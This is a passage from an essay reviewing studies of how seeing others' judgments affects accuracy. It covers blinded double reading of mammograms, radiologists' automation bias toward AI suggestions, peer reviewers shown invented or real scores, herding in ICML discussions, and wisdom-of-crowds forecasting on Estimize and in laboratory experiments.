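Most of the gain from blinding seems to come from second opinions that added new information. About one in five of the extra recalls found a cancer, close to the 22 or 23% of all recalls that did so under either procedure. If blinded readers had only lowered their threshold for suspicion, they would also have found more cancers, but each extra recall would usually have been less likely to reveal one.

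Independent readings could help radiologists catch more cancers. Suppose each radiologist alone would spot 70% of cancers, and the programme recalls a woman if either suspects cancer. Together they would catch 91% if their mistakes were unrelated, but only 70% if the second always copied the first. The actual difference between blinded and non-blinded reading was far smaller. Non-blinded readers evidently do not copy everything, and blinded readers can miss the same faint tumour. Studies of film mammography found that even non-blinded double reading detected more cancers than a single reader did.

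The extra recalls also led to more procedures. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, report that ultrasound-guided needle biopsies rose from 6.0 to 7.5 per 1,000 screens, and X-ray-guided biopsies from 6.6 to 8.1. That is about three more biopsies for each additional cancer that screening found. The original study still recommends blinded reading. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how one weighs an earlier diagnosis against the worry and discomfort of a false alarm. Of the three professions, mammogram reading has the best evidence that hiding a colleague's verdict made the panel more accurate.

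### When the first reader is an AI system

Radiologists increasingly work with software that marks suspicious areas or suggests a diagnosis. If they see its output before forming their own opinion, they are in the same position as a second reader who has seen the first reader's verdict.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, describes an influential experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

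| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the readings right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have unaided. The researchers also chose how many suggestions were wrong. With 12 wrong in 40, inexperienced readers would average about 62% correct. If they reacted the same way to a system that was wrong once in 20 cases, they would average about 77%.

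A smaller experiment on brain scans does include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 scans both with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated the false-alarm scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group's 30 readings probably came from just three people, so the lack of any effect among the very experienced readers may be due to chance.

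Raters can be swayed even when their scores don't change. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists chose both a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient after seeing a risk estimate from a language model. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the categories, but they did make the plans worse. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right category, they still changed the plan to fit the wrong estimate.

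Seeing an AI's verdict can also change raters' confidence without changing their scores. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees rated mammograms on their own, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers. When they changed a category, their reasons were split fairly evenly: the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or they gave no clear reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Giving more weight to confident raters would then partly count the AI's opinion twice.

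Keeping the AI's output hidden throughout would prevent these errors, but radiologists would also miss findings that the AI could have pointed out. Whether hiding it helps overall depends on how often the system is right when the radiologist is wrong, which experiments with deliberately planted errors cannot measure. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that direct evidence from breast-imaging workflows is still limited.

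## Scientific reviewers shown other reviewers' scores

Funding bodies and scientific conferences often ask each reviewer to score a proposal or paper alone, then show them what the other reviewers thought and let them revise their score. Researchers can therefore compare two scores from the same person for the same item, which they could not do with the records of drug committees and breast screening.

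Journals, funders and conferences differ considerably in how much they let reviewers share their views. Reviewers for *Nature* do not communicate with each other, and the editor decides from their separate reports. Panels at the US National Science Foundation and most large computer-science conferences add a discussion, and the journal *Science* lets reviewers read each other's reports before they finalise their own. Reviewers of the same grant proposal typically agree only slightly more than they would by chance, so most who see the other reviews will find that somebody disagrees with them.

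### Invented colleagues

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence among Experts*, tested how reviewers respond to such disagreement by fabricating it. They used a real Harvard Medical School competition that offered $500 or $1,000 for short proposals describing a health problem that computation might help solve. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals, with about nine reviewers for each.

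Reviewers first gave an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best) without seeing anyone else's. The next screen showed that score beside a range, such as 2–5, that the researchers had invented but attributed to other anonymous reviewers. The range always lay entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. For reviewers who had given a score from 3 to 6, the researchers chose the direction at random. Those who had given a 1 or 2 always saw a higher range, and those who had given a 7 or 8 always saw a lower one. All reviewers could then revise their scores. Awards depended only on the first scores, so the invented ranges could not affect applicants' funding.

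Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these reviews. All but one of the changes were toward the invented range, usually by a single point. In a control group of 30 reviews, reviewers saw only their own score again and had the same chance to revise it, and none did. That group is small, and if reviewers spontaneously changed one score in ten, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no changes in 30. But spontaneous changes clearly cannot explain a rate of 47%.

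Only the competition's staff could see who had revised what, so reviewers had little reason to worry about standing out. Most of the effect is therefore probably informational, like the influence Deutsch and Gerard found on students behind partitions, although people can also conform out of habit even when they are anonymous.

If two reviewers' opinions are equally noisy, each would get the most accurate estimate by averaging the two, so a reviewer who cares only about accuracy should nearly always change their score. By that standard, the 47% figure shows that these reviewers changed their scores too seldom, and it shouldn't be read as a measure of weakness. Teplitskiy made a similar point in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* (2019), saying that taking other opinions into account is generally good but that it is worrying that some groups of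 reviewers do it more than others.

When reviewers revise their scores toward each other's, the panel's average changes if some move more than others, and it shifts toward the scores of those who move least. Suppose one reviewer gives an 8 and another a 4, for a mean of 6. If each moves a quarter of the way toward the other, the scores become 7 and 5, which are closer together but still average 6. If only the second reviewer moves, the scores become 8 and 5 and the mean rises to 6.5.

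In this experiment, women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, even after adjustment for seniority, citations and confidence. The gap was largest in male-dominated subfields and disappeared where around 60% of a proposal's reviewers were women. The most-cited tenth of reviewers revised about 25 percentage points less often than less-cited colleagues. A reviewer's citation standing had almost no relation to how close their first score was to the other reviewers' real scores, and women's first scores were as close as men's. Women also reported about the same confidence in their reviews as men. Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that these groups differ in how they rate themselves against the people they imagine the other reviewers to be.

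Gender and citations can't be randomly assigned, so these are correlations. They still suggest that a diverse panel can lose some of its diversity when members revise their scores. Reviewers revised equally often whether the invented scores were labeled as coming from their own discipline or another one.

### High scores fall more easily than low scores rise

Reviewers who had given a 7 or 8 lowered their score 64% of the time after seeing lower scores, while those who had given a 1 or 2 raised theirs only 24% of the time after seeing higher ones.

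This could put risky projects at a disadvantage. Suppose a cautious proposal gets a 5 from both reviewers and a bold one gets an 8 and a 2, so both average 5. The cautious proposal's reviewers agree, so they have nothing to revise. If the bold one's reviewers revise their scores at the rates above, by one point when they do, the 8 falls to 7.36 on average and the 2 rises to 2.24. The bold proposal now averages 4.8 and loses, though neither reviewer meant to penalize risk. Funding agencies often say they want high-risk, high-reward research while applicants complain that safe projects win, and Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest this may be part of the reason. They did not measure how risky the proposals were, so this explanation assumes that bold proposals divide reviewers more.

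The comparison also has a problem, because the asymmetry appears only at the ends of the scale, where each group saw scores from only one direction. Among reviewers who gave scores from 3 to 6, chance decided whether they saw a range above or below their own score, and the two prompted revisions about equally often (50.0% and 47.9%). Reviewers may be more afraid of looking lenient than of looking harsh, but a reviewer who gives a 1 may also have found a fatal flaw, and higher scores from others are no reason to disregard it.

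*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) added a second competition with more at stake. It offered up to $50,000 each to five projects on the microbiome, the microbes living in and on the body, and had 92 reviewers and 50 proposals. This time reviewers saw a low, middle or high range of scores (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) chosen without regard to their own score, so some saw a range that agreed with it. They also had to explain why they did or didn't revise their scores.

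Across the two competitions, reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points relative to reviewers who saw agreement, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The difference is less certain among reviewers with middling first scores, who could have seen either lower or higher scores. For them, the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, which are nearly equal. Comparing only reviewers who started from the same score gives a cut of 0.66 and a rise of 0.50. Comparing each reviewer with themselves gives 0.91 and 0.51, but these estimates are much less precise. Lower scores probably do sway reviewers more than higher ones, but how much more is uncertain.

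The written explanations suggest this happened because low scores prompted reviewers to look again for weaknesses more often than high scores prompted them to look again for strengths. When reviewers had seen lower scores, 84.6% of their comments dealt with the merits of the proposal, such as its design or likely impact, compared with 73.9% after higher scores and 61.7% after scores that agreed with their own. One reviewer who had given a 5 dropped to a 3 after seeing scores of 1–3, explaining that the applicants had not controlled for a factor that affects gut bacteria. Another, who had given a 2 and saw scores of 4–6, replied that other people's evaluations had no influence.

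If the weaknesses are real, some of the revised scores may have been more accurate than the originals. But which proposals got the extra scrutiny depended on a random number. A panel's scores will also drift downward if it searches harder for flaws than for merits, even when every flaw it finds is real.

To estimate how real scores would have affected reviewers, Lane and colleagues selected 160 reviews in which the invented range contained the actual average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores, raised 14 and left the rest unchanged. Six of the ten proposals that would have won the first competition on their original scores still won after the revisions, as did three of the five in the second.

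The 40% figure is a share of winners, whereas studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* found that discussion on real grant panels moves only 10–13% of all proposals across the funding line. In the second competition, two winners lost their places to two other proposals, so four of the 39 proposals in this analysis changed status, or about 10%. In the first, eight of 33 did, or 24%. These rankings also rest on an average of only two or three scores per proposal, so small revisions could easily reorder them.

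Neither competition had an independent measure of how good the proposals were, so the results show that scores containing no information changed the rankings, but not whether the new rankings were worse.

### Choosing who speaks first

Real reviewers see arguments as well as scores, and in a discussion one of them must speak first. Earlier laboratory research had found that the first solution proposed in a group predicted the group's decision better than did the average of its members' prior opinions. In most of that research, however, the first speakers had chosen to go first. People who volunteer may be more assertive, and might have persuaded the group whenever they spoke.

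Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tried to separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of who is speaking at ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Three or four reviewers score each paper from 1 to 6. The authors reply, and the reviewers then read all the reviews and the reply and discuss the paper in a private online forum. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, oversees the discussion and helps decide whether to accept the paper.

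The researchers chose 1,544 papers that had middling average scores and some disagreement, since an early argument would be most likely to matter there. They randomly split the papers into two groups and sent requests to reviewers in two stages:

| | Papers | First request: open the discussion | Second request: join the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive group | 755 | Most favourable reviewer | Most critical reviewer |
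| Negative group | 789 | Most critical reviewer | Most favourable reviewer |

The researchers included the second stage because many reviewers never join a discussion. At NeurIPS 2016, another large conference, reviewers posted a message for only 30% of the reviews they were assigned. If the researchers had written only to the favourable reviewers in one group and only to the critical ones in the other, they would have changed who took part as well as who spoke first. A higher acceptance rate in the positive group might then have meant only that more supporters had taken part. Inviting both extremes for every paper kept the mix of participants similar, so the groups differed mainly in who spoke first.

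Reviewers were free to ignore the requests, but enough complied that the most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the positive group and 9% in the negative group. The reviewers who opened discussions had given the paper an average score of 4.03 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment, so they had no reason to discount the opening reviewer's opinion.

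The positive group had fewer acceptances (21% against 25%), although it should have had more if first speakers sway discussions. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .122), and the published version of the trial, *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (2023), reaches the same conclusion with a different test (p = .104). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. The requests changed who spoke first in only about 44% of discussions, so the effect on those papers could be larger. Dividing by 0.44 puts the upper limit at two or three points. Having a favourable reviewer speak first therefore seems to have helped papers very little.

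Scores did change during the discussions, with reviewers moving toward the average of their original, independent scores. In both groups, the spread of scores on a paper shrank by about a fifth. Favourable reviewers who spoke first lowered their scores slightly, and critical reviewers who spoke first raised theirs slightly. The average score for a paper rose by 0.01 points regardless of who had spoken first.

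The main caveats, as Stelmakh and colleagues set them out, concern what the trial compared and how cleanly:

- It tested only the two extremes. A first speaker with a moderate view, or an area chair, might have a different effect.
- The choice of borderline papers was imperfect. Area chairs later called 30% of the papers in the trial borderline, against 18% of the others. Including many clear cases would make herding harder to detect.
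- The two groups had similar participants on average, but some individual papers might still have drawn different people under the other order.
- Reviewers and area chairs handled several papers, so the outcomes were not fully independent. Restricting the analysis to 937 papers with less overlap gave 21% against 26% (p = .079), again in the opposite direction from herding.
- Openers may not have argued for their original score, since they had already read the other reviews. Their final scores were still about a point apart between the two groups, however, so most had probably not changed sides.

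The last caveat suggests that if a critical reviewer opens by softening their criticism, others may herd by following that shift instead of the original score, which would help papers in the negative group. The direction of the result fits this idea, but it could also be due to chance.

### Influence from the scores, but little from the order

The Harvard and ICML experiments tested different things, so their results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both collected independent scores before reviewers saw one another's opinions. The Harvard researchers then varied what reviewers saw, while the ICML researchers varied only who spoke first. Reviewers in every ICML group could read all the other reviews of their paper, so comparing the groups cannot show how much those reviews influenced them. The shrinking spread of scores suggests that the influence was quite large.

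The reviewers also saw different evidence. The Harvard reviewers saw what looked like unanimous disagreement with their scores, with no reasons given. A typical ICML reviewer saw two or three real reviews that disagreed with each other and included reasons, along with a reply from the authors, and so had more information to weigh than just the first message in the forum.

If critical scores generally outweigh favourable ones, average scores at ICML should have fallen, but they did not. The authors' replies to criticisms may have offset the effect, or critical scores may have less of an advantage when reviewers can read each other's reasons. The trial was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

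The independent first scores may explain the absence of a first-speaker effect in the ICML trial, but every reviewer wrote a report first, so there was no comparison group to test this. A reviewer who has already written a full report can compare the first speaker's view with their own. Members of the old FDA committees voted in turn without having recorded an opinion beforehand, and their order seemed to matter. Many conferences hide other reviews until a reviewer has submitted one, and the ICML result gives some support to this practice.

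### Pairs that agree mainly with each other

Convergence is good if it brings reviewers to the right answer. One way to check is to give the same case to several groups and see whether the groups reach the same answer.

In an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000), which Stelmakh and colleagues cite as a reason for their own trial, thirteen physicians reviewed the hospital records of patients who had suffered serious harm linked to abnormal laboratory results, such as dangerously low potassium. They rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. They then discussed each record in pairs, cleared up factual misunderstandings and rated it again.

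The researchers measured reliability, which is close to 0 when two physicians' ratings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm, within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Cause of harm, between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion made partners agree much more with each other, but hardly more with physicians who had discussed the same record in another pair. The verdict on a doctor's work still depended heavily on which pair received the record. A hospital that looked only at the first row would have wrongly thought its reviews had become far more dependable.

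A rough calculation makes the point more sharply. Treat the reliabilities as correlations and suppose the hospital uses the average of a pair's two ratings. If w is the correlation within pairs and b the correlation between pairs, then the correlation between two pairs' averages is

2b / (1 + w).

This gives 0.49 before discussion and 0.47 after for the cause of harm, and 0.21 before and 0.22 after for quality of care. Each physician's rating became slightly more dependable because it included some of the partner's opinion, but an average of the two physicians' ratings would have included that opinion anyway.

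Even before they discussed a record, partners also agreed more than strangers did. They had apparently learned each other's standards from earlier cases, much as sports judges do with open feedback. Having reviewers score separately first does not remove this influence when the same people keep working together.

The published ICML paper cites several studies that found a similar pattern in grant panels. Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between parallel panels, and sometimes it reduced agreement between them. Stelmakh and colleagues note that their trial makes the first speaker an unlikely cause of the agreement within panels, so what causes it is still an open question.

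Discussion can work better when many of the disagreements are plain mistakes. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, raters sorted information from scientific papers into categories, and their agreement rose from 45% to 88% after they talked. Many of the original differences came from misreading the text, which a colleague could point out, and the raters kept some real disagreements. Agreement within the group was misleading in the hospital reviews, so the increase alone isn't enough to show that discussion improved the ratings. But another group could also find the correct reading of a misread sentence, while there may be no such check on a judgement of how good a doctor's care was.

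### Sticking to one's own first score

When reviewers write down a score before seeing the others, those scores can't influence it, but the reviewers now have an earlier score of their own. Authors often complain that reviewers barely react to their replies. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers changed the score in only 9.8% of reviews. Anchoring on their own first scores could explain this.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, describe a randomised test of anchoring. The researchers needed to show reviewers a paper with a flaw that was nobody's fault, then a correction that nobody could dispute. Otherwise, a reviewer who kept a low score after the correction might be penalising the authors for the mistake or might find the correction weak.

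The experiment used a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The full animation showed the paper's method improving a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The 108 participants were all computer scientists who had a doctorate or were working toward one. Half of them saw the full animation from the start. The other half first saw a graph frozen on its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23. After they submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise. The cover story was that the research was about animations in scientific papers.

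| Average score | Frozen graph, first score | Same reviewers after the correction | Full graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

If the reviewers had been anchored, their revised scores would have stayed below those of reviewers who saw the full graph from the start. Their revised scores for the quality of the evidence matched that group's, while their overall scores closed about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining difference was well within the range of chance. A randomly chosen score from the full-graph group had a 50% probability of being higher than a randomly chosen revised score, counting ties as half.

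The first row is the better test. The frozen graph had lowered overall scores only slightly (p = .058), which left little room to detect anchoring. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, since the 95% interval around that 50% runs from 40% to 61%. Among the 13 least confident reviewers in each group, revised scores averaged 5.62 against 6.15. That might be a sign of anchoring in unsure reviewers, but the groups are far too small to tell.

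The study also put less social pressure on reviewers than a real conference would. Participants revised their scores in a private call, where no other reviewers could notice a change of mind and no authors argued with them. Reviewers whose colleagues can see their first score may feel more pressure to stand by it, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did with answers on paper. Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded these pressures to test anchoring on its own. Their result suggests that reviewers can abandon a first score when a new fact clearly contradicts it. At real conferences, weak replies from authors, or reviewers who never read the replies, may explain more of the unchanged scores than anchoring does.

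## Forecasters who could or could not see the crowd

The Harvard researchers invented the scores they showed to reviewers, so the reviewers had nothing to learn from them. Real colleagues often know something useful, and the main objection to isolating raters is that they can't learn it from each other's estimates. Forecasts are a good way to test this objection because everyone eventually learns the right answer.

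### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

Estimize, founded in 2011, is a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 2,516 of its users, about a third of them finance professionals. Each company's page showed all current forecasts and their average, called the consensus. The site also logged which pages users opened, so Da and Huang could tell who had looked at others' forecasts before making their own.

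Between 2012 and 2015, users who had looked at the crowd's forecasts came about 0.7 cents closer to the actual earnings than users who forecast the same earnings without looking. Adjusting for differences between individual users reduced this gap to about 0.3 cents. But when Da and Huang averaged the two sets of forecasts separately, the average of those made without looking was more accurate 59% of the time.

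That comparison isn't quite fair. Users made only about 36% of forecasts after looking at the page, so the average of the forecasts made without looking usually included more forecasts, which by itself makes an average more accurate. Users also chose whether to look, and those who did may have known less to begin with.

Da and Huang ran a randomised experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, randomly chosen users saw a page that hid the consensus and other users' forecasts. They could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts, so they were not completely isolated. The researchers paired each blind forecast with the nearest one by a user who had the normal page, and dropped pairs whose forecasts were made more than 24 hours apart. They kept the 103 earnings releases that had at least 15 pairs. The average of the blind forecasts and the average of the others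 therefore contained the same number of forecasts, and the two groups of users had similar track records.

Individual blind forecasts were worse by 0.2 to 0.3 cents, but their average was more accurate in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but a simple sign test gives about 0.02, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. The true effect of seeing other forecasts may be larger than the measured one, because users with the normal page could ignore the forecasts on it. Blind users also saw a message explaining the experiment, which might have made them more careful, but then their individual forecasts should have been better too.

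In a pilot with 13 of these companies, many users revised their forecasts soon after submitting them, when the site showed them what it had hidden. The average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the 10 advantages were tiny, typically about a fifth of a cent, though Da and Huang call the findings compelling. For the drug company Gilead, the revisions improved the average by almost 3 cents. Across all 13 companies, the average error was 22.9 cents both before and after the revisions, so seeing the hidden information after submitting a forecast did little harm here.

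### How better forecasts can make a worse average

Individual forecasts can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate, as with the three raters who each averaged the earlier scores into their own. Suppose four people forecast the earnings of a company that will earn 100 cents per share. In the open version, the last three see the first person's forecast and move halfway toward it.

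| Forecaster | Blind forecast | Error | Open forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 108 | 8 | 108 | 8 |
| Second | 104 | 4 | 106 | 6 |
| Third | 96 | 4 | 102 | 2 |
| Fourth | 92 | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| **Average error of the four** | | **6** | | **4** |
| **Error of the average forecast** | | **0** | | **4** |

The typical forecaster does better in the open version, but the group's average goes from exactly right to 4 cents too high. In the blind version, some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the errors cancel out. In the open version, nobody is too low, so nothing offsets the first person's mistake.

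An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem describes this exactly. If fᵢ is each forecast, c their average and z the truth, then

(c − z)² = average of (fᵢ − z)² − average of (fᵢ − c)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average individual squared error minus the forecasts' diversity, or how widely they spread around their own average. This gives 40 − 40 = 0 for the blind forecasts and 26 − 10 = 16 for the open ones. Seeing the first forecast reduced the average individual squared error by 14 but diversity by 30.

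The Estimize data from before the experiment show the same pattern. Forecasts made after seeing the crowd's had a smaller average squared error in 54% of cases, but they were also less diverse in 59%, and the loss of diversity usually mattered more than the smaller error.

Estimize users still relied heavily on their own information, though. Da and Huang's estimates imply that users who hadn't looked at the crowd's forecasts gave their own information about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their forecasts most accurate, and that users who had looked gave it about 1.2 times that weight. This excess weight made individual forecasts less accurate but probably helped the consensus. Players in laboratory cascade games also trust their own information too much.

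### Students who saw the average and students who didn't

Estimize users forecast one after another, so early forecasts could influence many later ones. In other experiments, everyone gives an independent estimate first and only then sees the others' estimates.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006. They gave five estimates in a row for each question and earned money for each estimate that came close. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw everyone's estimates.

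When students could see the others' estimates, their own moved closer together, but their collective error did not fall significantly. When the 12 estimates were ranked, the truth was about one place nearer the edge, so it was more likely to lie outside the range where most members agreed. The students nevertheless became more confident than those who had not seen the others' estimates.

The experiment found only that the crowd didn't clearly get better, though the paper's title suggests it got worse. By the identity above, if diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, cites a reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed this. So the students benefited from seeing each other's answers, even if someone who used only the group's answer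 would not have.

The collective error fell slightly, perhaps by luck. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed enormously high. Switzerland's true population density, for example, was 184 people per square kilometre, but the median first guess was 130 and the ordinary average was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged each group by its geometric mean, which is less sensitive to huge guesses and was a little too low on every question. But the students who saw an average saw the ordinary one, which was far too high and pulled their low guesses up toward the truth.

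### Networks with and without a dominant member

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether the effect depends on who can influence whom. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Everyone gave an independent estimate and then revised it twice.

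The researchers used three arrangements. In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average estimate of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In 13 centralised groups, one randomly chosen person was connected to all the rest, who saw only that person's estimate. In eight control groups, people could revise their estimates but saw nobody else's.

The decentralised groups improved. The table gives their results in standard deviations of the first estimates, so that estimates of candies and calories can be compared.

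| Decentralised groups | First estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Error of the group's average | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Spread within the group | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. It barely changed in the control groups (0.69 to 0.68), so extra time to think does not explain the gain.

In the centralised groups, whether the average improved depended on the central person's first estimate. The error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the opposite side. Across all the questions, the average did not reliably improve. A central person could help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, someone who says 120 will still pull the average toward the truth at first.

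Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues may have missed a similar improvement because their groups were small. In his simulations, experiments with their design failed to detect such an improvement more than half the time. Their result is therefore only weak evidence against a modest benefit.

Even the groups that improved looked more certain than they should have. Over two revisions, the error of the group average fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.62, while the spread within the group fell much more, from 0.96 to 0.55. The error therefore rose from about 0.7 times the spread to about 1.1 times, making the group's agreement a much worse guide to how far off its average might be.

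### Who gives way

As with reviewers who revise their scores, the group's average moves only when some people give way more than others. Suppose person i starts at xᵢ and moves a fraction aᵢ of the way to the average m. The average then changes by

average of aᵢ(m − xᵢ) = −cov(aᵢ, xᵢ),

where cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with high estimates move a larger fraction of the way. So the average falls if people with high estimates give way more, and rises if people with low estimates do.

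Suppose the true value is 100 and two people estimate 104 and 120, which average 112. If the first person moves a quarter of the way to 112 and the second moves halfway, they end at 106 and 116, and the average improves to 111. If the first moves halfway and the second a quarter, they end at 108 and 118, and the average worsens to 113. The estimates end up closer together in both cases, but the average improves only if the person who started further from the truth moves more.

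In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, people with larger errors made larger revisions, even after adjustment for how far their guesses were from the estimates they saw (a correlation of 0.25). They weren't simply deferring to known experts, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another. Apparently people had some sense of how good each guess was and were more willing to revise the poor ones.

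In decentralised groups, the stronger this tendency was on a question, the more the group's average improved (a correlation of −0.71 with the change in error). Much of that correlation follows from the arithmetic above, so it is weaker support than it seems. The existence of the tendency is more informative, but it may not exist everywhere. In the Harvard competition, the groups that revised least, men and highly cited reviewers, had been no more accurate at first.

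Da and Huang's study of Estimize gives another reason for doubt. It measured users' influence by how often others viewed their forecasts, with views by influential users counting more. Users with better past accuracy were no more influential, but other users gave less weight to their own information when the page included forecasts from influential users. When influential users raised the consensus while the company's share price was falling, the final consensus tended to get worse. Influential users thus played a part similar to the central person's in the experiment.

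Becker also tested whether people can learn from each other in a setting where overconfidence and optimism are common. In this experiment, 1,286 people with at least a year of investment experience predicted the prices of 55 stocks and other exchange-traded investments about four weeks ahead. For each investment, 40 people saw the average forecast of four others between rounds, and another 40 worked alone.

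Seeing other forecasts reduced the average individual error from 5.6% to 4.2%. The error of the group's average forecast hardly changed (3.3% to 3.0%, well within the range of chance), while the spread of forecasts fell by more than half. People whose first forecasts were in the least accurate quarter improved most, and those in the most accurate quarter did not get significantly worse.

### When a dominant member helps

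In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. They found that, compared with equal influence, concentrated influence tended to help when the first estimates included a few extremely high ones, and to hurt when the estimates were spread more evenly around their average.

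A few wild guesses can badly distort an ordinary average. Among the Swiss population estimates, a randomly chosen student would probably have been much closer to the true figure than the average of 2,644. If everyone moves toward one such student's estimate, the wild guesses lose most of their effect on the average. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues from a model that whether social influence helps or hurts depends on how accurate and diverse the crowd is at the start.

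This is a good objection to a blanket rule against dominant members but a weaker one to isolation, because someone who collects independent estimates can reduce the effect of wild guesses by taking the median. For the Swiss population question, the median is 130, much closer to the true value of 184 than the ordinary average is.

The case for letting forecasters confer is stronger when their skill differs. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* simulated groups and found that averaging independent estimates worked better than discussion when members were about equally skilled. When some were much better than others, discussion eventually did better because members learned whom to follow. This requires them to work together repeatedly and learn how accurate each person has been. An organiser with the same accuracy records could instead keep the forecasters apart and give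 the better ones more weight.

### Hiding the crowd for a while

A forecasting site can hide other users' forecasts at first and show them later. After the experiment, Estimize decided to do this for everyone, starting in November 2015. In its announcement, it told users that their own estimates might be less accurate than their peers' average but would still help build a better consensus.

Da and Huang found that the consensus beat the Wall Street average in 64.1% of cases over the following year, up from 56.7% for the same companies and the same quarters of the year before the experiment. The improvement remained when they compared crowds of similar size, but for crowds of more than 30 it was smaller (62.4% to 66.7%) and could have been due to chance. This fits the idea that the extra information from independent forecasts matters most when there are few forecasts.

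This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because no part of the site kept the old rules for comparison. Users may have become more skilled, or Wall Street analysts may have had a bad year. But the change was in the same direction as in the randomised experiment, and it covers far more companies.

Whether to hide the crowd's forecasts depends mainly on whose accuracy matters. Investors who will act on their own forecasts should usually see what others think. In Becker's stock experiment, the average of the independent forecasts had about 48% less error than a typical forecast, so most people would have benefited from moving toward it. Someone who needs the most accurate average has reason to keep forecasters from seeing each other's answers, because a forecast that only repeats the consensus adds no new information.

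Isolating forecasters should improve their average most when they would otherwise see early or popular forecasts before forming their own view, and when the most influential people are no more accurate than the rest. Sharing forecasts can improve the average when everyone has already committed to an estimate, no one dominates, and the people with the largest errors are the most willing to revise. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds, tries to create some of these conditions, but it cannot guarantee that those with the largest errors will revise the most.

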